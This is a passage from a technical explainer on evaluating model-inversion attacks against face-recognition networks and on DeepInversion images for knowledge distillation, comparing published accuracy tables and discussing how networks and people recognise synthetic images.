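Privacy researchers face a similar problem. In a face-recognition network, each class is a person, and a model-inversion attack tries to reconstruct that person's face from the trained network. Researchers usually count the attack as successful if a second network, trained on the same people's photographs, recognises the person in the reconstruction. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* examined how often this second network accepts a face that does not resemble the target.

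In the main experiment, an attack reconstructed faces from a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 people. A separate judge picked out the reconstructions that did not show the right person. For comparison, the researchers took the same number of photographs of people outside FaceScrub and assigned each one a random FaceScrub identity. They counted how many reconstructions an evaluating network classified as the target identity and how many photographs it classified as the assigned identity. A second experiment used a VGG16 trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces.

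| Source network | Evaluating network | Failed reconstructions accepted | Unrelated photographs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Inception-V3 | 89.04% | 0.94% |
| ResNet-18 | MaxViT, a vision transformer | 73.95% | 0.22% |
| VGG16 | FaceNet112 | 97.55% | 0.00% |

The network accepts very few unrelated photographs, so it does not simply accept any image. The paper concludes that many of the failed reconstructions contain adversarial features that transfer to the second network. MaxViT's result suggests that using a very different architecture gives only limited protection against this transfer when both networks were trained on the same photographs.

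The comparison probably exaggerates the effect. The unrelated photographs would resemble their assigned identities only by chance, whereas a failed reconstruction may still have the right hair, age and face shape. The evaluating network must also assign every image to one of 530 people, so a slight resemblance may be enough for a correct match. Photographs of lookalikes would have been a fairer control.

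The result also depends on who judged the reconstructions. The judge was apparently Gemini 2.0, a Google model that handles images and text, since the study uses its labels elsewhere. Gemini compared each reconstruction with four photographs of the target and answered yes or no. When humans judged instead, evaluating networks accepted 43.70% of the failed reconstructions, which is much lower than 89.04% but still far too high for a reliable test. The human check seems to have covered several attacks, so the two figures may not describe the same kind of image.

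The paper also tested dogs and everyday objects, which are closer to ImageNet's classes. From its published rates, we can calculate how much the odds that an image really matches its target improve when the evaluating network recognizes it. The evaluating network was an Inception-V3 in all three cases, and Gemini labeled which images matched.

| Images | Failed images accepted | Matches among all images | Matches among recognised images |
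|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub faces, from ResNet-18 | 90.1% | 28.4% | 29.4% |
| CIFAR-100 objects, from ResNet-18 | 57.7% | 45.0% | 51.9% |
| Stanford Dogs breeds, from ResNeSt-101 | 61.1% | 74.6% | 81.1% |

For faces, Inception-V3's recognition of an image tells us almost nothing about whether it looks like the person. Recognition is somewhat more informative for objects and dogs, but the evaluating network still recognises more than half of the images that don't look like what they are meant to show.

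These results apply to DeepInversion only by analogy. The attacks search among the outputs of a GAN trained on other photographs, so nearly every output looks like a face and the question is whose face it is. DeepInversion changes the pixels directly, with no generator to keep its images realistic, so it has more freedom to add faint non-natural patterns, although its feature-statistics loss imposes constraints that the face attacks lack. Telling a volcano from a teapot is also much easier than telling 530 faces apart. The analogy is probably closest for ImageNet's dog breeds, where an image can clearly show a dog but of the wrong breed.

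*Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* adds a theoretical argument that wrongly accepted reconstructions are mathematically equivalent to a known kind of adversarial example, an image that looks very different from the original but that the network still gives the original's label. The equivalence follows from the definitions, since both describe an image that the network accepts and an ideal judge rejects. It does not show what in the image makes the network accept it, so the case depends on the experiments.

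### Learning from the images

DeepInversion images also succeed in practice, because a new network can learn from them through knowledge distillation. A trained network, the teacher, assigns probabilities to every class for each image, and the new network, the student, learns to reproduce them. Yin and colleagues minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the teacher's and student's probabilities, so the student needs no correct labels.

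The teacher's probabilities, known as soft labels, contain more information than a single class name. Distillation usually spreads them more evenly by dividing the scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax. In the earlier softmax example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 3, which Yin and colleagues used on ImageNet, they become 45%, 32% and 23%. The student then learns more about how the teacher ranks the other classes.

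The table shows student accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs. DAFL is an earlier method that trains a generator to produce images for the teacher to label.

| Images used for training | VGG-11 teaches VGG-11 | VGG-11 teaches ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 teaches ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise optimised for the class alone | 13.55% | 13.45% | 13.61% |
| DeepDream | 36.59% | 39.67% | 29.98% |
| DeepInversion | 84.16% | 83.82% | 91.43% |
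| Adaptive DeepInversion | 90.78% | 90.36% | 93.26% |
| DAFL | – | – | 92.22% |
| Teacher's own accuracy | 92.34% | 92.34% | 95.42% |

A ResNet-18 learns almost as much from VGG-11's images as another VGG-11 does, so the images are useful beyond the teacher's architecture. The low scores for optimised noise show that soft labels alone are not enough. The student needs images on which the teacher's behaviour is informative about real photographs.

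Images do not have to look natural to train a new network. Yin and colleagues describe DAFL's images as unrecognisable, yet a ResNet-18 learned slightly better from them than from ordinary DeepInversion images. Soft labels are not essential either. In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated photograph and changed it until its final features in an ordinary network matched those of a target photograph. The results mostly resembled the starting photographs, but networks trained on them with the targets' labels still classified ordinary photographs well, even when their architecture differed from the original network's.

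On ImageNet, a student trained on DeepInversion images reached 73.8% accuracy, compared with 77.26% for its teacher. Both were ResNet50v1.5 networks, so this result does not test transfer to another architecture. The student also trained for 250 epochs, or passes through the images, and used mixup, which blends pairs of images. Yin and colleagues trained on the other image sources for only 90 epochs, so the fair comparison uses the results in the 90-epoch column.

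| Images used for training | Number of images | 90 epochs | 250 epochs with mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 215,000 | 76.1% | – |
| MS COCO photographs | 127,000 | 72.3% | – |
| DeepInversion | 140,000 | 68.0% | 73.8% |
| BigGAN | 215,000 | 64.0% | – |

MS COCO is a collection of photographs of everyday scenes that weren't gathered to represent ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The student still learned better from them than from DeepInversion images, although there were fewer of them and each epoch was therefore shorter. A street scene may not show any ImageNet class clearly, but the teacher might give it 40% for "traffic light" and 20% for "cab", and the student can learn from those probabilities. So an image can be useful in distillation without clearly showing one particular class. We don't know whether MS COCO would keep its lead with the longer schedule, which raised the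 DeepInversion student's accuracy by 5.8 points.

Student accuracy doesn't follow realism among the synthetic images either. BigGAN's images have a much higher Inception score than DeepInversion's, but this student was less accurate when trained on them. The order reversed when Yin and colleagues removed half of a ResNet-50's filters and retrained the smaller network, which reached 63.0% accuracy with BigGAN images, 55.9% with DeepInversion images and 66.0% with MS COCO photographs. A network's accuracy depends on the task, the number and variety of the training images and the training schedule, as well as on what the images look like.

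### Four combinations of recognition by networks and people

Networks can share non-natural features, so we need to know whether both people and other networks recognise an image. In the table, we assume that the source network recognises the image and that both people and the other networks recognise comparable photographs.

| | People recognise the class | People do not recognise the class |
|---|---|---|
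| **Other networks recognise it** | The image contains natural evidence for the class | The networks probably share non-natural features |
| **Other networks do not recognise it** | Natural evidence is present, but something interferes with the networks | The evidence is probably particular to the source network, or the optimisation produced a poor image |

People and networks may recognise the same image by using different parts of it. A person may see a bear's head while the networks respond mainly to a faint texture. One could test this by blurring the texture or covering the head and checking whose answers change. Even if the networks use the head, the source network may also rely on non-natural features that the image does not show. Ilyas and colleagues warn that methods designed to make explanations look more meaningful can hide features that the network uses. DeepInversion's smoothness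 penalties may have this effect.

If networks recognise an image and people don't, the most likely explanation is that the networks share features that aren't natural. The wrongly accepted faces are examples of such images.

If people recognised the class but networks didn't, that would be evidence that low transfer accuracy doesn't always mean the images are unnatural. Speckle or odd colours might cause networks to misclassify an image that people can still recognise.

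If neither people nor other networks recognise an image, it may contain only features specific to the source network, as many late-layer metamers seem to. Alternatively, the optimisation could have stopped too early or produced a poor image by chance.

Researchers would have to count these combinations image by image, because they cannot be worked out from separate averages. Suppose networks recognise 90% of a set and people recognise 60%. The share that both recognise could be anywhere from 50% to 60%, leaving 30% to 40% that only the networks recognise. The counts also depend on how researchers question people, since an easier question would move some images from the right-hand column to the left.
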